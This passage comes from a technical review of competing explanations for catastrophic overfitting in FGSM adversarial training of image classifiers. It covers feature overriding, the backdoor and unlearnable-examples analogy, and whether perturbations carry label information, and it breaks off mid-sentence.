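He and colleagues present self-fitting as an alternative to the view that FGSM perturbations become meaningless after the collapse. They attribute this view to Andriushchenko and Flammarion and to Kim and colleagues, among others. Pan takes a similar position. He and colleagues object that further training would then amount to ordinary training and clean accuracy would be high, but it is low, especially at large budgets such as 16/255. They conclude that after the collapse the attacked images follow a different distribution from both clean images and the earlier adversarial examples, and that the network has adapted to it.

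Lin and colleagues found even lower clean accuracy in collapsed networks at a larger perturbation budget and on a harder dataset. Plain FGSM training on CIFAR-10 at 32/255 gave a clean accuracy of 65.52%. On CIFAR-100 at 16/255, FGSM-RS training gave only 11.46%, compared with 42.21% for PGD-10. The idea that the perturbation is meaningless would not predict accuracy this low unless training had failed altogether.

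But a collapsed network does not always have low clean accuracy, even at 16/255. Lin and colleagues also tested adversarial weight perturbation, which disturbs the weights as well as the images during training. CIFAR-10 networks trained this way had 88.47% clean accuracy and 0% accuracy under AutoAttack. The collapsed FGSM-RS network in *Unveiling the Backdoor Mechanism* by Zhao and colleagues was also trained at 16/255 and had 80.80% clean accuracy. These networks may have relied less on self-information, but clean accuracy alone cannot confirm this.

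Even if the perturbations don't carry the label, a network trained only on heavily perturbed images may do worse on clean ones because it was not trained on any. One of Zhao and colleagues' collapsed ResNet-18 networks, trained on CIFAR-100 with FGSM-RS, correctly classified 39.40% of clean test images but 52.36% of images with random noise. Random noise contains no label, so it must have helped by making the test images more like the training images. Low clean accuracy is therefore evidence that a network has adapted to perturbed images, but not that it uses label information in the perturbations. The random-label test is better evidence of that.

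### A similar failure without the true label

If reading the true label causes the loss of robustness, training with an attack that does not use this label should prevent it. Kurakin and colleagues trained an ImageNet network with such an attack, a single step towards the class to which the network assigned the lowest probability. With a budget of 8/255, the network classified 74.5% of the attacked images correctly, slightly below its clean accuracy of 77.6%, so there was no sign of label leaking. But when the attack took several small steps towards the least likely class, accuracy fell to 3.0%, hardly better than the 1.8% of a network with ordinary training.

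A network can therefore resist a single-step attack and remain vulnerable to a multi-step one even if the single-step attack does not use the true label. This counts against label reading as a necessary cause, but less clearly against self-fitting in the broader sense, because the perturbation still depended on the network's weights and on the class it assigned the lowest probability. The network might have learned to recognize traces of these. Kurakin and colleagues also did not report whether the network was robust to multi-step attacks earlier in training, so it may never have had that robustness.

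## The feature overriding explanation

He and colleagues traced most of a collapsed network's accuracy on FGSM images to a single channel. In 2024, Zhao and colleagues used a similar division between channels to explain why the network fails under PGD. They argue that the perturbation raises the output of a few channels so much that these determine the prediction, even though the other channels keep the picture's features largely intact. They first called this feature coverage and later feature overriding.

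The alternative is that the perturbation destroys the picture's features. Suppose a network chooses between two classes by adding up evidence from its channels, and a positive total means the correct class. On a clean image, the channels that respond to the picture contribute +3 and the perturbation-sensitive channels contribute 0. An attack could leave the picture channels at +3 and push the sensitive channels to −5, for a total of −2. Or it could change the picture channels' contribution from +3 to −2. The network is wrong in both cases, but deleting the sensitive channels returns the total to +3 in the first case and leaves it at −2 in the second.

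### Which channels the attack changes

Zhao and colleagues trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 with FGSM-MEP, a form of single-step training that starts each attack from an accumulated average of the perturbations from earlier epochs instead of a random point. They trained with perturbations of up to 12/255, at which the network loses its robustness, and attacked it with perturbations of up to 16/255.

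The feature activation difference is the distance between the outputs for a clean image and its attacked copy at a given position in the network. It was measured at five positions, labelled A to E, each just after a ReLU. At positions A, B and C, it settled at a small value while training was stable, then jumped when the network collapsed.

To find out whether all channels contributed to the jump, they computed the difference separately for each one. Let a_k(x) be the grid of values that channel k produces for image x, and let N, H and W be the number of channels and the height and width of the grid. The score for channel k is

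$$T_k=\tanh\Big(\frac{100}{NHW}\sum_{x}\|a_k(x)-a_k(x+\delta)\|_2^2\Big),$$

where the sum runs over the test images. The function tanh squeezes the result into the range from 0 to 1, which hides how unequal the channels can be. A channel with a score of 0.99 has about five times the summed difference of a channel with a score of 0.5, and 26 times that of a channel with a score of 0.1.

In the collapsed network, most channels at position A had low scores, but a few had very high ones, and these were the same channels for different attacked images. In a stable network, all the scores were close to zero.

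Unlike the variance that He and colleagues used, the activation difference is small for channels whose output depends on the picture but barely changes under attack. For example, a channel that outputs 10 for some pictures and 0 for others has a high variance, but its activation difference is small if an attack changes its output by only 0.1.

### Masking the sensitive channels

If the sensitive channels override the others, the network should classify attacked images better when the sensitive channels are removed. To test this, Zhao and colleagues set the output of every channel at position A whose score exceeded a threshold to zero, and lowered the threshold in steps. They made the attacked images with FGSM, PGD, AutoAttack and C&W, an attack by Carlini and Wagner that uses the gap between class scores instead of the training loss.

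With a threshold of 0.99, accuracy on attacked images rose and accuracy on clean images fell only slightly. The trend continued at 0.5. At 0.1, clean accuracy dropped sharply because the mask covered channels that the network needed to recognize the picture. Masking the same number of channels as at 0.5, but choosing them by variance, gave lower accuracy on both clean and attacked images.

Masking channels can only remove information. If the network recognizes an attacked image once a few channels are masked, the remaining channels must already have held enough information to identify it. The recovery is therefore evidence that the attack overrides useful features rather than destroying them, at least for the images that the network recovered.

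The recovery does not measure robustness, however, because Zhao and colleagues computed all the attacks on the unmasked network and then fed the finished images to the masked one. An attack follows the gradient, and in a collapsed network changing the sensitive channels raises the loss fastest, so the attack would have disturbed the other channels little. An attacker who recomputed the perturbation on the masked network would have to target the picture channels directly and might well succeed. Attacks also tend to weaken somewhat when the network changes after they are computed. Variance-based masking altered the network to a similar extent but recovered less, which suggests that this weakening does not explain the whole recovery.

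He and colleagues pruned one channel from a collapsed network, and Lin and colleagues deleted large weights in early layers, but both saw almost no recovery under PGD. The studies differ in how they chose what to remove and in their training attacks. But the results would also be compatible if the small recoveries came from attacks recomputed on the altered network. The picture features could then be intact under the old perturbations but have no robustness to new ones.

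That reading also reduces the conflict with the data feature explanation, in which the network stops using its robust features. The masking experiment shows that a collapsed network still has features good enough to classify with, but they may be the easy, non-robust kind. An ordinarily trained network has excellent image features, none of them robust. Overriding might also explain why *Identifying and Understanding Cross-Class Features in Adversarial Training* found that classes share so few features on attacked images, since a few dominant channels could hide the shared features. Repeating that measurement with the sensitive channels masked would test this.

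Zhao and colleagues do not think the channels divide cleanly into two groups. Every mask they tried reduced clean accuracy, so even the most sensitive channels helped classify clean images.

### Suppressing and enlarging the differences

A stronger test is to control the activation differences during training. Zhao and colleagues did this in both directions.

To suppress the differences, they added a penalty on the summed squared difference over all channels at one position. They compared the attacked image with its randomly perturbed starting point instead of the clean image, since the network has already processed the starting point to compute the attack. The penalty therefore added only about one minute to a run of an hour and a half. The table shows the results at each position as they increased the penalty's weight, with a training budget of 12/255.

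| Position | Weight 100 | Weight 200 | Weight 400 | Weight 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Collapse | Collapse | Training fails | Training fails |
| B | Collapse | Stable | Stable | Stable |
| C | Collapse | Collapse | Collapse | Collapse |
| D | Collapse | Collapse | Collapse | Collapse |
| E | Collapse | Collapse | Collapse | Training fails |

Only position B prevented the collapse, and only at a weight of 200 or more. At 200, the network's accuracy was 74.08% on clean data, 29.65% under 50-step PGD and 19.72% under AutoAttack. The same weight also prevented the collapse at a training budget of 16/255 and on CIFAR-100.

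Zhao and colleagues suggest that position B is the most sensitive to the collapse. But the masking experiment located the overriding channels at position A, where the penalty either failed to prevent the collapse or stopped the network from learning at all. If the overriding starts in those channels, controlling them should have been enough. The successful penalty also covers every channel at position B, so it restricts how far an attack can move the network's features overall. It resembles the penalties on output scores and gradients that prevent the collapse under other explanations, and its success doesn't specifically support the idea that a few channels cause the collapse.

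The opposite intervention does target particular channels. At a training budget of 8/255, where this form of training is normally stable, Zhao and colleagues selected the highest-scoring channels at position B and added two terms to the loss. One rewarded the network for increasing the activation differences in these channels. The other trained it to classify attacked images correctly with these channels masked. This induced the collapse when applied to the top 10% of channels. The top 1% was too few to induce it, and with the top 20% the network failed to learn. Selecting the top 10% by variance also made training hard, which they attribute to including channels that mainly respond to the picture.

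This shows that large differences in a minority of channels can cause the collapse. It is weaker evidence about how an ordinary collapse begins, because the added loss creates the arrangement that the explanation describes. One term trains the chosen channels to react to the perturbation, and the other trains the rest of the network to work without them. Plain FGSM training has neither term, so the network would have to develop the same division by itself.

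### Adding noise at test time

If a collapsed network retains its image features, disrupting the perturbation before it reaches the sensitive channels might be enough to restore robustness. Zhao and colleagues added uniform random noise of up to 16/255 to every image at test time and found that collapsed networks then resisted PGD and AutoAttack. They conclude that the collapse may not need solving.

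The table compares networks on CIFAR-10. The collapsed and stable networks had a training budget of 16/255, and the PGD attack took 50 steps.

| Network | Noise at test time | Clean accuracy | PGD accuracy | AutoAttack accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | No | 94.40% | 0.00% | 0.00% |
| Ordinary training | Yes | 80.63% | 0.00% | 0.00% |
| FGSM-RS, collapsed | No | 70.97% | 0.16% | 0.00% |
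| FGSM-RS, collapsed | Yes | 85.75% | 46.55% | 26.89% |
| FGSM-MEP, collapsed | Yes | 88.45% | 58.48% | 43.53% |
| FGSM-MEP with differences suppressed, stable | Yes | 64.08% | 36.83% | 27.37% |

On these figures, the collapsed FGSM-MEP network scores higher than the stable one on every measure, by 24 points on clean images and 16 under AutoAttack. Zhao and colleagues call the effect attack obfuscation. The attack uses its perturbation budget on the sensitive channels, the noise disrupts the pattern those channels respond to, and the network classifies the image from its picture features.

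Experiments on other networks tested simpler explanations for why noise at test time makes a collapsed network more robust to PGD. Noise did not help an ordinarily trained network, so noise alone does not defeat PGD. Training on images with random noise accustomed a network to noise but gave it no robustness. Training on FGSM perturbations with extra noise gave some robustness, though considerably less than a collapsed network had with noise at test time. PGD changed many channels to a similar degree in these noise-trained networks, whereas its effect in the collapsed ones was concentrated in a few.

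The decisive question is whether the attacker took the noise into account. As Zhao and colleagues describe the test, they computed each perturbation first and added the noise afterwards, and their main paper describes no attack adapted to the noise. An attacker who knows about the defence would look for a perturbation that works on average over many draws of the noise δ_R:

$$\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty\le\varepsilon}\;\mathbb{E}_{\delta_R}\big[\ell(x+\delta+\delta_R,\,y;\,\theta)\big].$$

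In practice, this means averaging the gradients over several noisy copies of the image at each PGD step. The attack would then favor perturbations that still work when noise is added over those that depend on a delicate pattern. Until a collapsed network withstands such an attack, its accuracy with noise shows only that the usual perturbations are fragile, and other damaging ones may still exist within the budget.

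Judging by the published numbers, the apparent robustness may depend on the attack. Accuracy was lower under AutoAttack than under PGD by about 9 points for the stable network, 15 for the collapsed FGSM-MEP network and 20 for the collapsed FGSM-RS network. With a training budget of 10/255, the collapsed FGSM-MEP network was 10 points ahead of the stable one under PGD but slightly behind it under AutoAttack, at 19.45% compared with 20.07%.

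Zhao and colleagues also found that attacks computed on stable networks did little damage to a collapsed one. But such attacks aren't tailored to the collapsed network's own weaknesses.

The fragility still needs an explanation. Zhao and colleagues argue that perturbations against less robust networks withstand less noise. The ordinary network in the table contradicts this as a general rule, because it has no robustness and the perturbations against it withstood the noise completely. Something particular to collapsed networks must make the perturbations against them fragile. Channels tuned to a fine pattern would have this effect, as would a loss surface so curved that a small displacement changes the loss greatly.

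### Distortion in the early layers

The sensitive channels must get their sensitivity from the weights that feed them. In *Layer-Aware Analysis of Catastrophic Overfitting*, Lin and colleagues found that the largest singular values nearly tripled in the early layers. They also tested when each layer changes by saving the network before, during and after the collapse. At each stage, they randomly perturbed the weights of a single convolutional layer (the 1st, 5th, 9th, 13th or 17th) and measured how much the loss changed.

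At peak robustness, the loss was fairly flat for every layer, and the early layers were less sensitive than the later ones. As the collapse began, the early layers became sensitive first, while the later ones changed only slightly. After the collapse, the early layers were by far the most sensitive.

The position of the early layers does not fully explain this. A change in the first layer passes through all the others, which can magnify it, but that was also true before the collapse, when the early layers were the stable ones. The test cannot determine whether the change began in the early weights. If later layers start to rely heavily on one early channel, disturbing that channel's weights will do more damage even if the weights have not changed. The tripled singular values suggest, though, that the early weights did change.

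Lin and colleagues attribute the sensitivity to "pseudo-robust shortcuts", large weights in the early layers that let the network classify single-step attacks correctly without becoming robust. *Time-Efficient Evaluation and Enhancement of Adversarial Robustness in Deep Neural Networks* (Lin, 2025) keeps this explanation and adds the broader claim that ordinary, robust and catastrophic overfitting all involve a network memorizing particular training patterns too strongly.

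To prevent the shortcuts from forming, Lin and colleagues disturb the weights during training, in the direction that raises the loss. The size of the disturbance in layer l of L is proportional to

$$\lambda_l=\beta\left(1-\Big(\frac{\ln l}{\ln (L+1)}\Big)^{0.3}\right),$$

where β sets the overall strength. With 17 layers, the second layer gets 35% of the first layer's disturbance, the fifth gets 16% and the last gets less than 1%. At a budget of 16/255, this gave FGSM-RS training 64.83% clean accuracy and 15.69% under AutoAttack, where it had otherwise collapsed.

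In the variations they tried, disturbing only the first layer was not enough to prevent the collapse, so the shortcut is not confined to the first filters, where He and colleagues found their dominant channel. Disturbing all layers equally did prevent it, but clean accuracy fell to 30.00%. Random disturbances weighted towards the early layers also worked, but less well, with 11.22% accuracy under AutoAttack. The shortcut therefore seems to need stable early weights, and almost any persistent interference with them disrupts it. The interference also flattens the loss around the weights, which may help in other ways.

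These results point to the same general location as feature overriding does, and they add a plausible source for the large activation differences. They do not explain why the picture features should survive, and Lin and colleagues argue that a network that relies on the shortcut bypasses real robust learning.

### From overriding to a backdoor

In April 2026, Zhao and colleagues revised their explanation in *Unveiling the Backdoor Mechanism*. They kept the idea that a collapsed network has a separate pathway for the perturbation, now citing as evidence that its perturbations are no longer separated by class. But they replaced overriding with what they call diverse forward predictions.

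After the collapse, the network classifies FGSM images at least about as well as clean ones, and it classifies clean images and images with only the random starting perturbation about equally well. Since the network can still recognize an image without any attack, Zhao and colleagues argue that it need not depend on the perturbation to recognize an attacked one. It may combine both pathways or use the data pathway alone. But the gradient comes mostly from the adversarial pathway, so FGSM directs its perturbation there.

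A pathway can dominate the gradient without dominating the prediction, because the gradient depends on how fast an output changes and not on how large it gets. Take a single adjustable pixel and let the score for the correct class minus the score for the wrong one be

$$s(\delta)=0.4-5\delta+0.5\sin(100\,\delta).$$

The first two terms represent the picture pathway, and the sine term represents the adversarial one. At δ = 0, the picture pathway has a slope of −5 and the adversarial pathway a slope of 50, so the attack lowers the pixel. This is the wrong direction, and it is set by the sine term, even though that term never contributes more than 0.5 in either direction. A full step of −0.1 raises s to 1.17, making the network more confident in the right answer than before. Raising the pixel by 0.1 would have lowered s to −0.37 and produced a wrong answer.

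This version has the advantage of explaining how a collapsed network can do well on FGSM images without using any information from the perturbation. But the evidence does not rule out overriding. Zhao and colleagues proposed overriding in 2024 mainly to explain why the network misclassifies images under PGD and similar attacks, whereas the later comparison concerns images that the network classifies correctly. A pathway could have little effect on FGSM images and dominate when PGD activates it more strongly.

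Accuracies alone also don't show whether the network used one pathway or both on a given image. The random-label test by He and colleagues comes closer to showing this, and its result depends on the perturbation budget. At 16/255, their collapsed network nearly always predicted the label encoded in the perturbation, so the perturbation clearly overrode the image. At 8/255, the image still had more influence than the perturbation.

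*Unveiling the Backdoor Mechanism* aims more broadly to connect the collapse to two known ways of corrupting training data. In a backdoor attack, someone adds a small pattern, the trigger, to some of the training images so that the network learns to assign any image with the trigger to a chosen class. Unlearnable examples carry a perturbation in every training image but keep their true labels. The network learns to classify images by the perturbation instead of the picture and fails on clean images. The table summarizes the comparison by Zhao and colleagues.

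| | Backdoor attack | Unlearnable examples | Collapsed network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Images with the trigger or perturbation | Assigned to the attacker's class | Assigned to the true class | FGSM images assigned to the true class |
| Clean images | High accuracy | Low accuracy | Moderate to high accuracy |
| Other adversarial attacks | Low accuracy | Low accuracy | Low accuracy |

Unlearnable examples are the closest match, since in both cases every training image contains a perturbation that agrees with the label. The last row adds little, because any network without adversarial training fails under attack.

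The main difference is in clean accuracy. A network trained on unlearnable CIFAR-10 images can score around 10%, no better than chance, while the collapsed FGSM-MEP network reached 88.07%. Zhao and colleagues attribute the gap to the strength of the trigger. When they weakened the perturbation in unlearnable data, clean accuracy stayed close to normal, and it broke down only above a certain strength. They describe the collapse as learning from unlearnable data with a weak trigger.

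Another parallel is that noise easily disrupts the perturbations that control the network's behaviour in both settings. Adding uniform noise to a training set in which each image had its own unlearnable perturbation raised clean accuracy from 13.58% to 94.22%.

The analogy describes the adversarial pathway once it exists, but not how it forms. An attacker plants a backdoor trigger or an unlearnable perturbation before training and does not change it. In FGSM training, the perturbation comes from the network's own gradient and changes with every update, and for many epochs it works as a real attack. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that their earlier work did not explain why the pathway emerges.

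### Fine-tuning and outlying weights

If a collapsed network resembles a backdoored one, methods for removing backdoors should help it. Zhao and colleagues waited until a network collapsed at 16/255, fine-tuned it on clean images for one epoch and then resumed single-step training. Without the fine-tuning, all three runs of FGSM-RS and all three of FGSM-MEP ended collapsed. The table shows how many runs out of three stayed stable once training resumed.

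| Fine-tuning on clean images | FGSM-RS | FGSM-MEP |
|---|---|---|
| All layers | 3 | 3 |
| First few layers only | 0 | 1 |
| First few layers reset and frozen, the rest fine-tuned | 3 | 1 |
| First few layers reset, all layers fine-tuned | 3 | 3 |
| As above, with a limit on how far the weights move | 3 | 3 |

Zhao and colleagues write that the benefit is short-lived and that the collapse tends to return, but in seven of their ten cases, all three runs stayed stable to the end. The FGSM-RS network with all layers fine-tuned finished with 73.79% clean accuracy and 34.35% accuracy under PGD-10. The collapse returned in every run that fine-tuned only the first layers of an FGSM-RS network.

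Surprisingly, an epoch of training on clean images can help adversarial training recover. It likely moves the weights far enough for FGSM to produce effective attacks again, and further adversarial training then restores robustness. He and colleagues saw a similar recovery when they removed the dominant channel and continued training, but their network collapsed a second time. A resumed run may also have had less time left to collapse again.

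Fine-tuning only the first layers failed, even though the shortcut is supposed to be there. The shortcut does little harm to clean accuracy, so training on clean images may not remove it. Resetting those layers erases the shortcut regardless of the data, and this worked much better with FGSM-RS, even when the reset layers stayed frozen during fine-tuning.

Backdoors that an attacker plants by altering the weights directly suggested another place to look. Zhao and colleagues compared the weights of stable and collapsed networks and found that the collapsed ones had outliers, weights very far from the average of their layer. They then added a penalty aimed at these outliers. If m_l is the average absolute value of the weights in layer l, each weight w in that layer contributes

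$$\exp\!\Big(\frac{|w-m_l|}{m_l+10^{-5}}-10\Big)\,|w-m_l| .$$

The exponential concentrates the penalty on weights far from the average. It multiplies the penalty by about 0.0001 for a weight at a distance of m_l from the average, by 1 at ten times that distance, and by about 148 at fifteen times.

All three runs with the penalty were stable at 16/255. FGSM-RS ended with 74.84% clean accuracy, 36.21% under PGD-10 and 15.70% under AutoAttack. The corresponding figures for FGSM-MEP were 65.33%, 40.06% and 22.21%. An ordinary penalty on the squares of all the weights did not prevent the collapse, so shrinking the weights in general does not explain the result.

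Zhao and colleagues also tried clipping, which cut back any weight whose ratio to the layer's average exceeded the same threshold. This removes all the outliers, so it should have stopped the collapse if the adversarial pathway needed them. Collapse became less frequent, but training was unstable and the network could still relapse. Apparently the network can build such a pathway from weights below the limit, or the penalty does more than remove outliers, perhaps by changing how the weights develop before they become extreme.

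The penalty also worked on unlearnable data, which is some of the best support for the backdoor comparison. Zhao and colleagues trained networks on CIFAR-10 images with one fixed perturbation per class and tested them on clean images.

| Size of the planted perturbation | Ordinary training | With the weight penalty | Adversarial training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4/255 | 17.50% | 86.71% | 86.95% |
| 6/255 | 10.05% | 86.48% | 86.89% |
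| 8/255 | 9.85% | 46.57% | 86.32% |

For planted perturbations of up to 6/255, restraining a few extreme weights worked as well as adversarial training and took less than half the time. At 8/255, it was much less effective. Zhao and colleagues reason that a network can easily associate a strong perturbation with the label, so it doesn't need extreme weights to detect it. A weak perturbation has to be amplified first, and they think the extreme weights in a collapsed network do this. On that view, the extreme weights indicate how faint the pattern is. FGSM perturbations must then still be faint in this sense at 16/255, because penalizing extreme weights prevented the collapse there, even though the perturbation was twice as large as the strongest planted one.

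## Do perturbations after the collapse carry label information?

Researchers agree that FGSM perturbations stop harming a network once it has collapsed, but they disagree about what the perturbations then contain. Under the gradient misalignment and data feature explanations, the perturbations are ineffective noise, so the network effectively continues training on clean images. Under the self-fitting and backdoor explanations, the network can recover the correct label from them.

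In one sense, every FGSM perturbation contains the label. Anyone who has the network's weights and the clean image can compute the perturbation for each of the ten labels and see which one matches. This works just as well before the collapse, so the dispute is really about whether the collapsed network uses the label. The two views make different predictions:

| Measurement | If the perturbation is noise | If the perturbation is a signal |
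|---|---|---|
| Clean accuracy | Rises towards that of ordinary training | Can stay low, because clean images lack the signal |
| FGSM accuracy | About the same as with random noise of equal size | Can exceed clean accuracy, because the signal corrects mistakes |
| Attack computed with a wrong label | The network still predicts the picture's class | The network often predicts the wrong label |

Clean accuracy is a poor test of whether the perturbations carry label information, because it varies widely across collapsed networks and training on perturbed images can lower it even when the perturbations carry none. The other two measurements are more informative.

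### When the attack corrects mistakes

On ImageNet, Kurakin and colleagues' FGSM-trained network classified 76.6% of clean images correctly, but 88.7% of images attacked with FGSM at 8/255. Half of the images in every training batch were unmodified, so a lack of clean training images cannot explain the gap.

They also compared attacks that used different labels during training. After 90,000 training steps, they tested each network with FGSM at 8/255, using the true label.

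| Label used by the training attack | Clean accuracy | FGSM accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| No attack | 76.8% | 37.9% |
| True label | 74.9% | 85.3% |
| Class the network predicts | 76.4% | 40.9% |
| Class the network considers least likely | 76.3% | 76.2% |

Only training with the true label raised FGSM accuracy above clean accuracy. When a network classifies an image correctly, its predicted class is the true label, so attacks using either one produce the same perturbation. The attacks differ only on images the network gets wrong, where the true label is new information. Training with the predicted class gave almost no protection against FGSM, which suggests that the high accuracy came from learning to use this information.

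Two papers on training with CIFAR-sized images also find evidence in the images that the network misclassifies. *Taxonomy Driven Fast Adversarial Training* (2024) tracks label flipping, in which the attack turns a misclassified image into a correctly classified one, and finds that the share of misclassified images that flip rises sharply at the collapse. *Improving Fast Adversarial Training Paradigm* (2024) also reports a strong connection between label flipping and attacks on images that the network already misclassifies. Noise would occasionally correct a mistake by chance, but it should not correct a large share of them.

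However, the results of Zhao and colleagues fit the noise view better. The table shows the test accuracy of their collapsed ResNet-18 networks at 16/255. The middle column gives the accuracy on images with only the starting perturbation, before the gradient step.

| Dataset and training method | Clean | Starting perturbation only | FGSM |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, FGSM-RS | 80.80% | 83.16% | 76.62% |
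| CIFAR-10, FGSM-MEP | 88.07% | 88.34% | 80.03% |
| CIFAR-100, FGSM-RS | 39.40% | 52.36% | 47.41% |
| CIFAR-100, FGSM-MEP | 67.40% | 67.73% | 54.74% |

All four networks, and four others with a different architecture, were less accurate under FGSM than with the starting perturbation. If these networks used a label signal, it did not make up for the damage the attack still caused. On CIFAR-100, the FGSM-RS network was more accurate under FGSM than on clean images, but random noise alone raised its accuracy even more. On training images, however, accuracy under FGSM was at least as high as with the starting perturbation, so any label signal may have been useful mainly on images used in training.

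Plain FGSM training gave a very different result. The collapsed network of He and colleagues had 99.3% FGSM accuracy, and the attack corrected almost all of its mistakes. In FGSM-RS, the random start changes the perturbation for the same image and label from epoch to epoch, which may make a label signal harder to learn.

### Perturbations that look like noise

Most of the evidence for the noise view comes from the perturbations themselves. Ortiz-Jimenez and colleagues examined FGSM perturbations on CIFAR-10 images with injected class patterns. Before the collapse, the perturbations partly resembled these patterns, as expected when the attacked network relies on them. After the collapse, the resemblance disappeared, even though the network now relied on the patterns almost exclusively. The perturbations also shifted from low-frequency to high-frequency variations.

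This shows that FGSM no longer targeted the features that determined the network's predictions on clean images. The perturbations could still have contained a usable label signal, because such a signal doesn't have to resemble any feature of the images. For example, a filter that responds strongly to fine detail could detect one in a high-frequency pattern. The network was also unlikely to learn to read labels from the perturbations in this experiment, because the injected patterns already gave it nearly perfect clean accuracy, which left almost no mistakes for a label signal to correct.

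A related experiment suggests that the availability of a high-frequency signal is not enough to cause the collapse at 8/255. Ortiz-Jimenez and colleagues removed the fine detail from the CIFAR-10 images and trained with FGSM. The network no longer collapsed at 8/255, where its robust accuracy was 47.0% instead of zero, but it still collapsed at 16/255. If the collapse began with the network learning a high-frequency signal, removing the fine detail should have made that signal easier to learn, because less of the image would interfere with it.

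Zhao and colleagues compared the perturbations of different classes at 16/255. They took the sign pattern of each image's gradient and measured the Wasserstein distance between classes, the least average change needed to turn one set of patterns into the other. The classes were clearly separate in a stable network from epoch 5, but the distance between them was 0 in a collapsed network from epoch 20. A two-dimensional UMAP plot, which places similar items close together, also showed the classes overlapping completely.

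The distance of exactly zero is probably due to rounding or to comparing some summary of the patterns. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 colour values, and two finite sets of different patterns of that length would not normally be at zero distance. Even an approximate overlap is surprising if the perturbations are supposed to carry label information. The perturbations indicated the class most visibly in the stable network, where they still worked as attacks.

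### How a network could read a label that an observer cannot see

A perturbation can look like noise and still be readable by the network that produced it. Suppose there are two classes, with labels y = +1 and y = −1, and the network can work out from the broad shapes in a picture x a pattern k(x) of n values, each +1 or −1. The pattern changes from picture to picture as if at random, in the same way for both classes. Let the perturbation be

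$$\delta=\varepsilon\,y\,k(x).$$

Over many images, each pixel moves up as often as down in both classes, so the two classes have identical distributions of perturbations. An observer who sees only δ cannot do better than guess the label. The network can multiply the perturbation by its pattern and add up the result:

$$\sum_{i=1}^{n} k_i(x)\,\delta_i=\varepsilon\,n\,y .$$

The sign of this sum is the label, and the network needs both the picture and the perturbation to recover it.

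Real networks could produce such a code because their gradients depend on which ReLU units are active. The active units vary from image to image, so the same label can change the perturbation differently for each image. This would reconcile the class overlap and the loss of alignment with the wrong-label test, in which He and colleagues found that collapsed networks often predicted the attacker's label.

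This explanation conflicts with Zhao and colleagues' argument that all images of a class share a pattern, because a code that differs for every image contains no such pattern. It also does not explain why FGSM lowered test accuracy in their own collapsed networks.

### The search for universal triggers

Zhao and colleagues propose that perturbations from collapsed networks contain a universal class-discriminative trigger, a component that is the same for all images of a class and different between classes. To isolate it, they keep a running average of the sign patterns for each class t:

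$$m_t \leftarrow 0.9\,m_t+0.1\,\bar{s}_t ,$$

where $\bar{s}_t$ is the average sign pattern over the images of class t in the current batch. Whatever differs from image to image tends to cancel, and whatever the images share remains. They then add a term to the training loss that rewards the network when the sign pattern s of an image in class t is far from this average:

$$\ell_{\text{aux}}=-\alpha\,\|s-m_t\|_2 .$$

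The term prevented the collapse with both training methods, on both datasets and in both architectures that Zhao and colleagues tried. For the ResNet-18 trained with FGSM-RS on CIFAR-10, PGD-10 accuracy at the end of training rose from 0.00% to 33.99%. For FGSM-MEP it rose from 11.40% to 37.25%, but with an α 100 times larger. They conclude that universal triggers exist, but add that these contribute only marginally to the perturbations with FGSM-MEP.

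If the classes overlapped perfectly, their averages would be identical and no such trigger could exist. But a comparison of distances could miss a faint trigger. Suppose each of the 3,072 signs in a perturbation matches a fixed class pattern with a probability of 55% instead of 50%, independently of the others. Two perturbations from the same class then agree at 50.5% of the positions, compared with 50% for two classes with unrelated patterns. The difference is about 15 positions, while the number varies by about 28 by chance, so pairs from the same class are hardly more alike than other pairs. If a network compared a perturbation directly with the class pattern, there would be about 307 more matches than mismatches, over five times the typical chance variation of 55. In practice, neighbouring pixels are not independent, which would make the signal less clear, but the two findings need not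 contradict each other.

Still, the training result is only indirect evidence for a trigger. Every sign is +1 or −1, so the squared distance between s and the class average is

$$\|s-m_t\|^2=n-2\,s\cdot m_t+\|m_t\|^2 .$$

If the average is held fixed, the distance can increase only if s agrees less with the average. The term therefore penalizes anything that perturbations of the same class have in common, including the class differences that Zhao and colleagues saw in the stable network. It may prevent the collapse by making the attacks more varied, even if no trigger would have formed without it.

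The sign function in the formula is constant except at zero, so the term as written would give the optimizer no gradient. The training code presumably uses a smooth substitute. In that case the term changes how the network's gradients depend on its weights, as GradAlign does, and this could stabilize training by itself.

Another comparison by Zhao and colleagues gives little evidence that perturbations within a class share a strong pattern. These perturbations were less similar to each other in FGSM training than in PGD training, although the network's predictions on the attacked images were more similar. Zhao and colleagues suggest that PGD finds directions related to the content of the class. A direct test would be to add the class average m_t to images of other classes and count how often the collapsed network predicts t.

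### Label patterns that work on other images

Pan, Tang and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Mitigating Catastrophic Overfitting in Fast Adversarial Training via Label Information Elimination*. They computed an FGSM perturbation for each label on a single source image, such as a uniform grey one, and added these perturbations to other images. After the collapse, a perturbation could make the network much more likely to predict the label used to compute it.

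They used plain FGSM and the same training setup as He and colleagues. The table gives two rates, averaged over several random seeds. The first appears to be how often adding the perturbation raised the probability of its label, which should be about 50% by chance. The second appears to be how often the network then predicted that label, which would be 10% by chance.

| Source image | Probability rises, 16/255 | Label predicted, 16/255 | Probability rises, 8/255 | Label predicted, 8/255 |
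|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform mid-grey | 81.8% | 44.5% | 53.5% | 10.5% |
| Average of the training images | 81.4% | 45.5% | 53.8% | 10.6% |
| One test photograph | 73.1% | 26.1% | 51.2% | 10.1% |
| Random noise | 50.7% | 11.1% | 48.7% | 9.9% |

At 16/255, this is better evidence for a universal trigger than the success of a training penalty is. The source image was unrelated to the image the network classified, so at least part of the signal must have been common to both. Featureless images worked best, perhaps because they had no content to alter the gradient. But the result varied greatly between runs, with a standard deviation of 27 points in the second rate for the mid-grey image.

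At 8/255, the perturbations hardly transferred. But when He and colleagues computed the perturbation on the image itself in their wrong-label test, a network trained at 8/255 predicted the attacker's label about 40% of the time. These results suggest that the signal at 8/255 depends on the particular image, as in the example with the key, while at 16/255 part of it is shared between images.

However, whether a network can use the label information in a perturbation depends on more than the size of the budget. Kurakin and colleagues' ImageNet network reached 86.2% accuracy under FGSM even at a budget of 2/255, far above its clean accuracy. Its images had many more pixels than CIFAR-10 images, so weak evidence at each pixel could add up to a clear signal. The network was also trained with budgets of up to 16/255, so it may have learned the signal from larger perturbations and then recognized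 weaker versions.

### Removing the label pattern during training

Pan, Tang and colleagues turned this finding into a training method, label information elimination training (LIET). For each class c, they compute a label pattern on a grey image:

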